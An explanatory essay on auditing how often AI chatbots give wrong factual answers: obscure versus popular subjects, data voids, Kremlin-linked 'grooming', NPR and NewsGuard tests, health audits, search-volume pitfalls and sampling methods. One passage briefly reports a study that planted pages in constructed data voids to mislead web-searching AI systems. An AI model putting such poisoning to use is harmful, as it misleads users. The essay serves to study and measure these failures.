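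The best recent models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts researchers have tested, but they have more trouble retrieving the rare ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without web access on 2,150 facts. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to that fact and asked it to complete the passage. They then asked four ordinary questions about the fact, and counted the model as knowing it only if it usually got all four right.

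Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered immediately, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason first raised these figures to 95.9% and 83.4%.

The "missing" percentages are not error rates, because the test is strict and two of its four questions are reversed, giving a detail and asking for the name. A model may know where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. An auditor should put the two directions in separate question groups, since a correct answer in one direction is weak evidence that the model can answer in the other.

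Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 write about each of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, again from memory. Software then compared each statement with the subject's Wikipedia article. Depending on the category, the articles supported 74% to 88% of statements about popular subjects and 50% to 63% of those about obscure ones.

Part of that gap comes from the method. Articles on obscure subjects are often short, so they are less likely to confirm a true statement. When the software could also use other Wikipedia pages, the gap shrank from 14–25 percentage points to 8–14. In a simpler check on river lengths, GPT-5's typical error was also larger for obscure rivers (99 km) than for popular ones (51 km), even though the obscure rivers were generally shorter.

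Some models give less complete answers about obscure subjects, but only slightly less accurate ones. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, then compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. These sources supported 79.2% of GPT-5.4's statements about the most popular subjects and 75.7% about the least popular. Its coverage fell more, from 38.7% of the facts in the sources to 24.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 had a larger drop in accuracy, with support falling from 63.0% to 51.2%.

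The instructions encouraged the models to say less by telling them to expect fewer facts about unpopular subjects and to return an empty list if they knew nothing. Someone who asks a chatbot for one particular fact gives it no such encouragement. Even with these instructions, GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of 100 nonexistent things, such as the "Valdora Strait", and Llama 4 Scout did so for 91.

An answer about an obscure subject can also be correct but incomplete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on little-known facts with more than one documented account. The strongest models almost always gave at least one verified answer, but Gemini-3.1-Pro gave the complete set only about half the time. An auditor who accepts any correct answer would miss the omissions.

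*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject, such as giving a politician's birthplace as the city where they made their career, from errors with no such basis. The first kind made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Answers about popular subjects were still more accurate overall, but their mistakes may be harder for users to notice.

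### How much obscurity changes the order

A higher error rate on obscure subjects does not necessarily make them better places to start. The rivers that Braslavski and colleagues used show why. In 2024, the 81 most popular rivers received a third of all views of English Wikipedia's river articles, or about 254,000 views each. The least popular third of the views was spread over most of the other 40,000 or so rivers, at roughly 500 each. Suppose that each view were a question to GPT-5, and that every statement Wikipedia did not support were an error:

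| | A popular river | An obscure river |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 254,000 | 500 |
| Error rate | 26% | 50% |
| Wrong answers a year | about 66,000 | 250 |

The obscure river's error rate is roughly double the popular river's, but the popular river gets 500 times as many questions. An auditor choosing between the two should check the popular one. Yet the 81 popular rivers would account for less than a quarter of all wrong answers about rivers, and the obscure ones for about 44%. The errors about obscure rivers are spread so thinly that nobody could find them by checking one river at a time. A maker would do better to change how the system responds when it has little information, for example by having it express uncertainty.

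Query volume becomes a less reliable guide as systems improve. If the error rate on common questions is 26%, the rate on rare questions can be at most four times as high, because it cannot exceed 100%. But if the error rate on common questions is only 0.1%, a rare question with a 20% error rate is 200 times as likely to be answered wrong. It will then produce more wrong answers than a common question even if people ask it only a hundredth as often.

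### Adding web search

Many AI systems now look things up before they answer. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions whose answers change over time. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. Accuracy on everyday questions is probably higher, because experts had rewritten some of the test questions until leading models consistently failed. On the easiest set of questions, GPT-5.4 with search got 85.7% right.

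These two models still failed mainly because of misleading pages, even though they often found the right page too. Suppose someone asks who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year. A search may return an old page that reports a tie that has since been broken, and a new page that names Taylor Swift, who holds the record among artists but not among everyone who worked on the albums. A model that relies only on the newest page will give the wrong answer.

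Hu and colleagues did not compare popular subjects with obscure ones, so their results do not show whether search closes the gap. There is some reason to expect search to help most with obscure subjects. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a set of tests of factual accuracy, includes such subjects in its web-search test because models often have not stored enough about them. But search can only help if somebody has published a reliable page about the subject.

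### Data voids

Researchers who study chatbots use "data void" more broadly than First Draft did, to mean any subject with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may repeat claims from the unreliable pages.

This idea is central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news websites, reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected deliberate "grooming", or flooding the web with false articles so that AI models learn them in training or find them when they search.

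In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a lack of good sources was a better explanation. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

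Three of the prompts were about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had widely debunked. The other ten were about narrow details that mainstream outlets had mostly not covered, and these produced the Pravda citations. If grooming were working, the well-known falsehoods should have produced citations too.

This is only moderate evidence, because there were just three prompts about well-known falsehoods and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. The two explanations are also compatible, because a propagandist can look for a subject with few reliable pages and publish false ones. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda sites work this way, since the sites translate pro-Kremlin articles in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but other propagandists could. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) constructed 56 data voids, planted pages in them,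 and found that AI systems with web search were vulnerable.

Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users will seldom receive such falsehoods, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. That seems plausible, though they note that little evidence exists on what people ask chatbots in real life. If they are right, an auditor who works in order of query volume will almost never reach these questions. The auditor has to look for them separately, for example by checking whether a search on the subject returns any reliable pages.

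AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack, who also led the study of rumours in the 2022 American midterms. NPR described the finding in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. It may not take much to fill such a data void. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, which covers four leading models' responses to 63 fabrications from influence operations, found that even one published fact-check could move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it outright. An outside auditor cannot repair somebody else's model, but might improve the answers of several systems by publishing one good page.

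### Fifteen state-spread falsehoods

In August 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR published a test in which it and NewsGuard asked AI systems about 15 false stories. NewsGuard supplied the stories, which Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "Did this happen?", and a leading question that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

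In mid-July, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access. NPR collected ordinary results from four search engines, and AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this counted as "muddled", and one that did none counted as a complete failure.

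On average, the six chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery, as did Google's AI Overview. AI summaries did worse than the chatbots but still debunked more than half of the falsehoods. Google's summaries usually debunked them, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

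The muddled answers could be misleading. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

NPR also asked whether people would be better off with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and compared these failures with complete failures by AI systems. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries failed more often. This comparison favors search engines, because a search passed if it returned even one good link, which a real user might not click. Both chatbots and AI summaries may therefore compare better with search engines than these results suggest.

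With only 15 stories, a different selection could have changed the results noticeably. NewsGuard's own audits use a broader mix of prompts, including some that imitate people trying to produce propaganda. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose less steeply, from 26% to 35%.

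### The objection that such questions are rare

Google disagreed with NPR's method. Its spokesperson said the test questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

Google is probably right that questions like these hardly affect its overall error rate. Suppose it shows a billion AI Overviews a day, and one in 100,000 responds to a question about a falsehood spread by a state. That would be 10,000 answers, and if a quarter were wrong, 2,500 people a day would be misled. Correcting all the wrong ones would lower the overall error rate by only 0.00025 percentage points. NPR's results therefore don't estimate how often AI answers are wrong in general.

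But the 2,500 people would still be wrong about who bombed a monastery. When a question is rare, fewer people see a wrong answer, but it does each of them just as much harm. The priority formula already accounts for rarity through query volume, so rarity should not count again as a reason to ignore the errors. If a panel gave these errors a severity weight of 50, one day of them would count as much as 125,000 trivial mistakes.

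Outsiders also cannot check how rare the questions are. A question that is rare over a year may be common in the week a false story breaks.

Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and Bing no longer shows AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR passed on to Microsoft. Repeating the same test would therefore give better results, even if the systems were no better at handling the next false story. An auditor who wants to measure progress needs new stories each time.

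### An audit of health answers

Researchers publishing in the medical journal *BMJ Open* also chose subjects where they expected errors. *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an April 2026 press release from BMJ Group, describes the study. The researchers asked each of five chatbots ten questions on each of five subjects prone to misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. They judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

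The study's figure of one half is not a good estimate of how often chatbots give bad health advice. The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledged may have overstated the problem. They also ran the test in February 2025, and the leading models have changed greatly since then.

The differences between questions are more useful to an auditor. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Nutrition is a popular subject, so popularity does not guarantee good answers. This may be because health authorities publish clear advice on vaccines, while much of what people read about diets comes from those selling them, but the study did not test this. The form of the question also mattered. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic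 answers.

Both audits chose questions the system seemed likely to get wrong, much as fact-checkers start with claims they doubt, and both found far more errors than checking popular questions would probably have found. Auditors could combine the two approaches by first listing subjects on which the system is likely to be wrong, then ranking the questions within that list by query volume, much as fact-checkers use popularity to choose among doubtful claims.

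### Familiar questions and new ones

Some popular questions have high error rates because they are new. In this invented example, the same number of people ask two questions in one week:

| | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | Who bombed the monastery? |
|---|---|---|
| Times asked this week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Times asked in an average week last year | 95,000 | 0 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 20% |
| Wrong answers this week | 500 | 20,000 |

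People have asked about the Eiffel Tower for decades, so many reliable pages cover it, and answers to common questions about it appear many times in the text used to train AI models. Developers have also had time to hear complaints about familiar subjects. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, researchers criticised Google in 2015 for giving visibility to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, and Google responded by moving those results down the page.

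When a question is about a recent event, the model's training may have ended before the event happened, so the answer depends on what a search finds. In the first few days, most of the relevant pages may come from people spreading a false story. The figures from the 2022 midterms suggest that a fact-check often takes several days to appear. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits test claims in the month when they are spreading, and that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results because chatbots start to cite newly published debunks. The error rate may therefore be highest when the question is asked most often.

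Some new questions are easy to answer. Millions of people may ask who won last night's match, but official results appear within minutes. A familiar question, such as who the German chancellor is, can become difficult when its answer changes, because the web still holds years of pages that were once correct. Auditors' answer keys also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues examined mistakes in the reference answers they were using, they traced 86% to changes in the facts or the supporting web pages.

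New questions rank higher in trending lists than in yearly totals, which favour familiar ones. An auditor with weekly counts can tell new questions from familiar ones by comparing this week's count with the weekly average for the past year. Questions whose counts have risen sharply should be among the first to get a small pilot test, especially if a search on the subject finds few reliable pages.

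## Why many searches do not mean a falsehood is spreading

A sharp rise in searches for a subject is a good reason to test an AI system's answers about it, but weak evidence that a false claim is spreading. Researchers sometimes give this evidence too much weight. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, concluded from search volume that fact-checkers in many countries had missed viral falsehoods.

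Anyone who ranks rumours by searches in order to prevent harm relies on three premises:

1. The more people search for a subject, the more people have seen the false claim about it.
2. The more people have seen the claim, the more people believe it.
3. The more people believe it, the more harm it does.

All three hold for some claims, but the ranking can be badly wrong when they all fail at once. In this invented example, one rumour is a celebrity death hoax, and the other is a notice with the wrong voting date that people forward in private chats.

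| | Death hoax | Voting notice |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| People who have seen the claim | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| People who believe it | 15,000 | 120,000 |
| People it harms | 15 | 6,000 |

The hoax attracts 25 times as many searches as the notice, largely because people doubt it. It harms 15 people, who give money to a fake memorial fund, while the notice causes 6,000 people to miss the vote.

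### Whether searchers have seen the claim

People's questions can give early warning of a rumour, as they did with Dettol. But a count of searches for "5G" does not distinguish people who had heard a rumour about it from those who just wanted a phone.

People can also first come across a false claim by searching, although this seems fairly uncommon. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) used data from American volunteers who installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The researchers also recorded which results the volunteers clicked and what else they visited.

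In 2020, an unreliable news site appeared on 0.72% of the average participant's Google result pages. Unreliable news sites made up 2.03% of the results people clicked and 1.86% of everything they visited. The first figure counts pages of results rather than links, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that people's own choices led them to unreliable news more often than Google did.

In 2020, about 12% of participants made 90% of all visits to unreliable news. The people who see the most falsehoods may therefore have little effect on search totals, especially if they go straight to their favourite sites. Robertson and colleagues rated whole websites rather than individual claims, so their figures don't show how many searchers saw any particular rumour.

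What searchers see also depends on the search engine. *Googling the Big Lie* (de León, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) used 360 automated browsers in Ohio, California and London to search for news about the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American election. On Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing, simple denial was the most common way articles countered the claim. But Google also returned articles that thoroughly debunked the claim or gave another explanation, while in some locations DuckDuckGo and Bing returned many that supported it or failed to debunk it. The same number of searches could therefore lead to very different numbers of exposures to the falsehood.

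Counting only the phrases that believers use would not solve this problem, because broad searches such as "voter fraud 2020" returned more articles supporting the claim than narrow ones such as "sharpie marker ballots Arizona".

### Whether searchers believe the claim

People often look something up because they doubt it, which is why Snopes and Lead Stories find searches useful. A high search count may therefore mean that a false claim has reached many people but convinced few of them, since people who are already convinced have little reason to search.

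Searching doesn't always settle the doubt correctly. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles. In the first, 3,006 people read articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged some of them to search online before deciding whether each one was true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

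Encouraging people to search raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large for articles three to six months old and for articles about COVID-19.

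The fifth experiment recorded people's search results. Searching increased belief among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. When people copied the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine", and 63% of searches for that phrase returned at least one unreliable site. Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none.

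This seems to conflict with the finding that narrow searches about election fraud were no worse than broad ones. A likely explanation is that mainstream outlets had covered the specific election rumours in detail. Hardly any reliable site used the phrase "engineered famine", so searches for it led to a data void.

These experiments don't show that people who search for a rumour usually believe it. In the first experiment, participants who were encouraged to search still did not rate the false article as true in nearly two thirds of their judgements. Participants also searched because researchers asked them to, and people who search because they are already suspicious may read the results more critically.

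*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. In that study, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The results may differ because the false claims were different, or because better information was available about the claims in the videos.

Search counts therefore don't measure how many people believe a claim. But if searching can leave people more misinformed, auditors have good reason to check the search results, including any AI answer at the top of the page.

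The number of people who believe a falsehood is also an unreliable measure of the harm it does. One believer can carry out an attack like the one on the Pizzagate restaurant, while a false claim about who won a football match could do almost no damage even if a million people believed it.

### Claims that spread without searches

Some falsehoods spread widely but produce few searches. Someone who receives a doctored photograph may not know what words to type, and someone who gets a false message from a trusted relative may never think to check it.

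A tip line partly solves this problem. A fact-checking organisation advertises a WhatsApp number, and people forward anything they want checked. The results from India are the best evidence that requests for checks can track what is spreading.

*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compared messages sent to a tip line during the 2019 Indian election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. Of the images shared at least 100 times in those groups, 67% also reached the tip line. Among the most-shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tip line before they appeared in the groups. The three images submitted to the tip line most often were all false, and at least 60 people submitted each one.

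Text messages had lower coverage. Only 23% of those shared more than 100 times reached the tip line. Published fact-checks covered even less, matching 10% of the most-shared groups of similar texts.

The researchers could see only the public groups they had joined, so an image that reached the tip line before it reached those groups may already have circulated privately for weeks. Private circulation may also explain why only a quarter of the distinct images sent to the tip line matched anything in the public groups. The rest may include both images that were popular in private chats and images that hardly anyone saw.

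Tip lines also receive a lot of material that fact-checkers cannot use. Kazemi and colleagues asked a journalist to examine 559 groups of similar text messages, and only 257 contained a checkable claim. Many of the others were advertisements, spam or questions about the tip line itself. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025), about 66% of the tips studied were out of scope or lacked enough information for fact-checkers to debunk them. None of the 451 users in that study had sent tips to more than one organisation, which suggests that each tip line has its own audience and that a claim common on one may be absent from another.

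Even so, a tip line count is better evidence of spread than a search count, because a person who forwards a message has seen it, while a person who searches for "5G" may have seen nothing false. Auditors who want to know which rumours are spreading should prefer counts of requests about specific messages to counts of searches about broad subjects.

### A warning from Google Flu Trends

Researchers have already tried to use searches to measure the spread of influenza. Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. *Social media: A new tool for outbreak surveillance* explains that Google compared 50 million common searches with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), then built its model from the 45 that matched best. The estimates came out a week or two before the official figures,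 and early reports put their accuracy at 97%.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic in the United States, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google adjusted the model, but it later began to overestimate flu levels. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that in February 2013 it was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. According to BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*, the same research found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

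One explanation is that news about flu led healthy people to search for it. Another is that people with other illnesses searched for similar symptoms. Both problems also affect searches for rumours. The news problem continued after Google's project. In *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, flu searches peaked around the time interest in COVID-19 rose, without a matching peak in reported flu-like illness.

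Researchers could see that the flu estimates were wrong because official figures arrived within a couple of weeks. But nobody publishes a weekly count of how many people have seen or believed a rumour, so a ranking based on searches could be equally wrong for years without anyone noticing.

Search data were still useful when combined with other evidence. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that combining Google's estimates with slightly older CDC data, and regularly readjusting the model, gave substantially better results than using either source alone. An auditor tracking rumours could also combine searches with tip line requests and counts of posts, and treat a claim as spreading only if at least two of the three are rising.

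### Why AI answers are different

An AI provider doesn't need to assume that searches track exposure to a rumour, because its log gives a close count of exposures to its own answers. If 10,000 people receive a wrong answer about a viral cure, that is 10,000 exposures whether or not the rumour is spreading.

Some evidence also suggests that AI answers change what people believe. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed AI-written fact-checks to participants in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. A wrong answer may be similarly persuasive, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

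Outsiders lose much of this advantage when they use web search data in place of the log. Suppose people search the web for two questions equally often, but ask a chatbot one of them ten times as often as the other. The search data would rank the two equally, even though people see the chatbot's answers to one ten times as often.

Even the log does not record whether people repeat an answer. If each of the 800 people who get a wrong answer about honey in a month tells two others, 2,400 people have heard it. The company's count of exposures is therefore a minimum. An auditor could allow for this by giving a higher severity weight to errors that people are likely to repeat, such as errors in advice for new parents, but would have to guess how often people repeat them.

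### Questions that people ask in public

Some AI answers are public. On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply to a post, often asking "is this true?", and Grok answers in the same conversation. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a similar service, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

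Public answers don't necessarily reach many people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. So a few dozen people may see an answer that one person requested, but there is little sign that most answers spread further.

A post can attract many fact-checking requests and still be true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026 that asked whether a post was true. Grok had given a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts, and it judged 51.4% of them to be true. Counting every request separately, which gives more weight to posts with more requests, lowers the figure to 46.9%. Posts that attracted many questions were therefore only slightly more likely to be judged false.

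Grok's mistakes probably don't explain this result. When Perplexity judged a sample of the same posts, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Even if Grok misjudged one in five true posts and one in five false ones, the real share of true posts would be about 52%.

By comparison, Wack and Warren found that only 8% of the claims in a large collection of professional fact-checks were rated true. Fact-checkers select claims they already suspect are false, while the public also doubts true claims. A list of what people question is therefore less reliable for finding falsehoods than a fact-checker's list. But if about half the posts on it are false, it is probably still much better for this purpose than a list of popular posts. It can also show where people need confirmation that something is true, which fact-checkers seldom publish.

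The kind of question may be more informative than the number of questions. Bobek and colleagues compared the posts people asked Grok about with those that received Community Notes. After they accounted for a post's engagement and other factors, the number of questions did not predict whether it would get a note that raters found helpful. But 2.23% of posts that people asked Grok to verify got such a note, compared with 0.60% of posts they only wanted more information about. An auditor could separate "Is it true that honey is safe for babies?" from "What can a six-month-old eat?", because the first suggests that somebody has heard the false claim.

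Outsiders have begun to use these requests to find claims worth investigating. Indicator, a publication about online deception, runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests to Grok. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) is appropriately cautious, describing a large number of requests as a sign that a post may contain viral misinformation "or a newsworthy claim".

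Public answers also let outsiders measure error rates. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many people asked Grok about an AI-made video that appeared to show damage to an airport in Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31% of Grok's answers confirmed the damage before the post received a Community Note. The answers improved once Grok could cite the note. With a private chatbot, outsiders would have had to ask the question many times and could not have known what answers other people received.

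People who ask Grok questions in public differ from AI users as a whole. Those who requested fact-checks from Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about posts by Republicans. A ranking based on questions to either bot would partly reflect the politics of its users.

### Questions from small groups

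A question that matters greatly to a small group can never rank high on total volume. Suppose a minority language has 50,000 speakers and one in ten asks a chatbot about the voting deadline, for a total of 5,000 questions. A celebrity question in a language with 100 million speakers reaches the same total if only one speaker in 20,000 asks it.

Neumann and Wolczynski (2023) explored this problem in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* by simulating how true and false claims would travel through a real network of Twitter followers. The network had a majority community with about 75% of the users, a minority community, and a small group of experts. One subject mattered more to the majority and another to the minority.

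Software predicted how far each claim would spread and how many people would think it worth checking, then ranked the claims by the product of the two predictions. The simulated fact-checkers checked either the highest-ranked claims overall or an equal number from each subject. Any claim they found to be false disappeared from the network. The figures below show how much fact-checking improved the accuracy of each community's beliefs, with more weight given to the subjects that mattered to that community.

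| | Highest-ranked overall | Highest-ranked in each subject |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the majority | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Benefit to the minority | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Benefit to the whole network | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Majority's benefit divided by minority's | 1.94 | 1.32 |

Dividing the checks between subjects increased the minority's benefit by about a fifth, but reduced the whole network's benefit by about a sixth. The researchers also tried to help the minority by training the software on equal numbers of popular claims from each community. Both communities benefited more, but the majority gained most of the improvement, so the gap did not narrow.

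Neumann and Wolczynski say their results can help rank different approaches but do not predict how large the effects would be in reality. Their simulation had only two subjects and assumed fact-checkers always knew which one a claim belonged to. With hundreds of subjects and many overlapping groups, dividing the work fairly would be much harder.

An auditor of AI answers could reserve some checks for each language or region and use the priority formula within each. The auditor could also rank questions by the share of a group that asks them rather than by the number of people. The voting deadline would then be near the top, because a tenth of the language's speakers asked about it. Severity weights can also help, but not when a group's questions are so rare that the auditor never sees them.

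### Inflated counts

Some questions rank too high because the count includes automated requests. A bot or a company's own tests can send the same question thousands of times. Nobody reads the answers, so an auditor should remove these requests before estimating exposures.

A few enthusiastic users can also distort a count. In the data that Bobek and colleagues collected, 76.8% of users asked Grok only one question, while the most active 1% accounted for 8.56% of all activity. Auditors can notice such distortions more easily if they count how many different people ask a question as well as how many times it is asked. For example, 40,000 questions about honey probably reflect real interest among parents if they come from 35,000 accounts, but if they come from only 50, somebody may be using a program to send them. Counting accounts also makes it harder for a group to push a question up an auditor's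 list, since the group would need thousands of convincing accounts.

Some requests are also not serious questions. Someone may tag Grok under a post just to mock its author, for example. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify requests to Grok, and it labeled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or containing no question. Excluding these requests raised the share of posts judged true only slightly, from 51.4% to 53.2%. But a post that attracted a lot of mockery could still rise far up a ranking based on query volume.

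Suppose a chatbot suggests the question "Can babies eat honey?" to ten million people and 1% click on it. Those 100,000 clicks are weak evidence of what parents were wondering, but 100,000 people may still read the answer. An auditor should therefore include suggested questions when counting exposures to an AI system's answers, but leave them out when estimating public interest. The chatbot's maker should check the answers before displaying the questions, since it is choosing to direct people to those answers.

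News coverage has a similar effect. If a television programme debunks a false cure, thousands of viewers may ask a chatbot about it that evening, even though few believe it and the rumour may already be fading. Those questions are misleading to a fact-checker trying to measure how far the rumour has spread, but they matter to an auditor of the chatbot because it could answer any of them wrongly.

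## Sampling answers to estimate the overall error rate

Checking answers in order of priority doesn't reliably show how often a system is wrong overall, as the earlier example of common and rare questions showed. To estimate the overall error rate, an auditor has to choose at least some answers at random.

### Why the top of the list is not enough

Suppose an AI system's questions fall into three bands according to how often people ask them.

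| | Common | Middling | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers given | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of distinct questions | 1% | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| Error rate | 2% | 6% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Wrong answers per 100,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Multiplying each band's error rate by its share of the answers gives 1.2%, 1.8% and 2.0%, which add up to 5.0%. This is the traffic-weighted error rate, in which each question counts as often as people ask it. An auditor who checks only common questions will report about 2%. Checking 10,000 common answers instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate for common questions, not the overall rate. Rare questions produce 40% of the wrong answers, and this audit would find none of them.

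Counting every distinct question once leads to the opposite mistake. The rare band then makes up 90% of the total, and the estimated error rate is about 18.6%. That figure is some indication of how well the system handles the full range of questions people ask, but the chance that a given answer is wrong is still 5%.

### Drawing answers from the log

A maker can number every answer the system gave in a month and have a computer pick 600 of the numbers at random. A question that people asked a million times has a million chances of being picked, so popular questions get the right weight without the auditor having to sort questions into groups.

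In the example, the 600 answers would include about 360 common, 180 middling and 60 rare ones, with about 30 errors in total, or 5%. Some sampled answers will contain no factual claims. The auditor can discard these and draw more, and the remaining answers will still be a random sample of the factual ones.

Chance will move the result up or down. For a random sample of *n* answers and an error rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin is roughly:

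$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 600 answers and a true error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points, so the audit's estimate could easily fall anywhere from 3.3% to 6.7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. The estimate for rare questions alone has a margin of ten points either way because it depends on only 60 answers.

### Sampling within bands

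The auditor can learn more about rare questions by drawing 200 answers from each band. This would turn up about 56 errors in 600 answers, or 9.3%, which is too high because the sample contains too many rare questions. The correction is to divide each error by the chance that the auditor would select that answer:

$$\text{Estimated error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers the system gave, *y* is 1 if a sampled answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *π* is its chance of selection. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If the system gave 100,000 answers, the calculation is:

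| | Common | Middling | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers checked | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 300 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 50 |
| Errors found | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong answers they represent | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The total is 5,000 wrong answers in 100,000, or 5%. The overall margin of error is slightly smaller than with a simple random sample (1.6 points instead of 1.7), and the margin for rare questions falls from 10 points to about 5.5.

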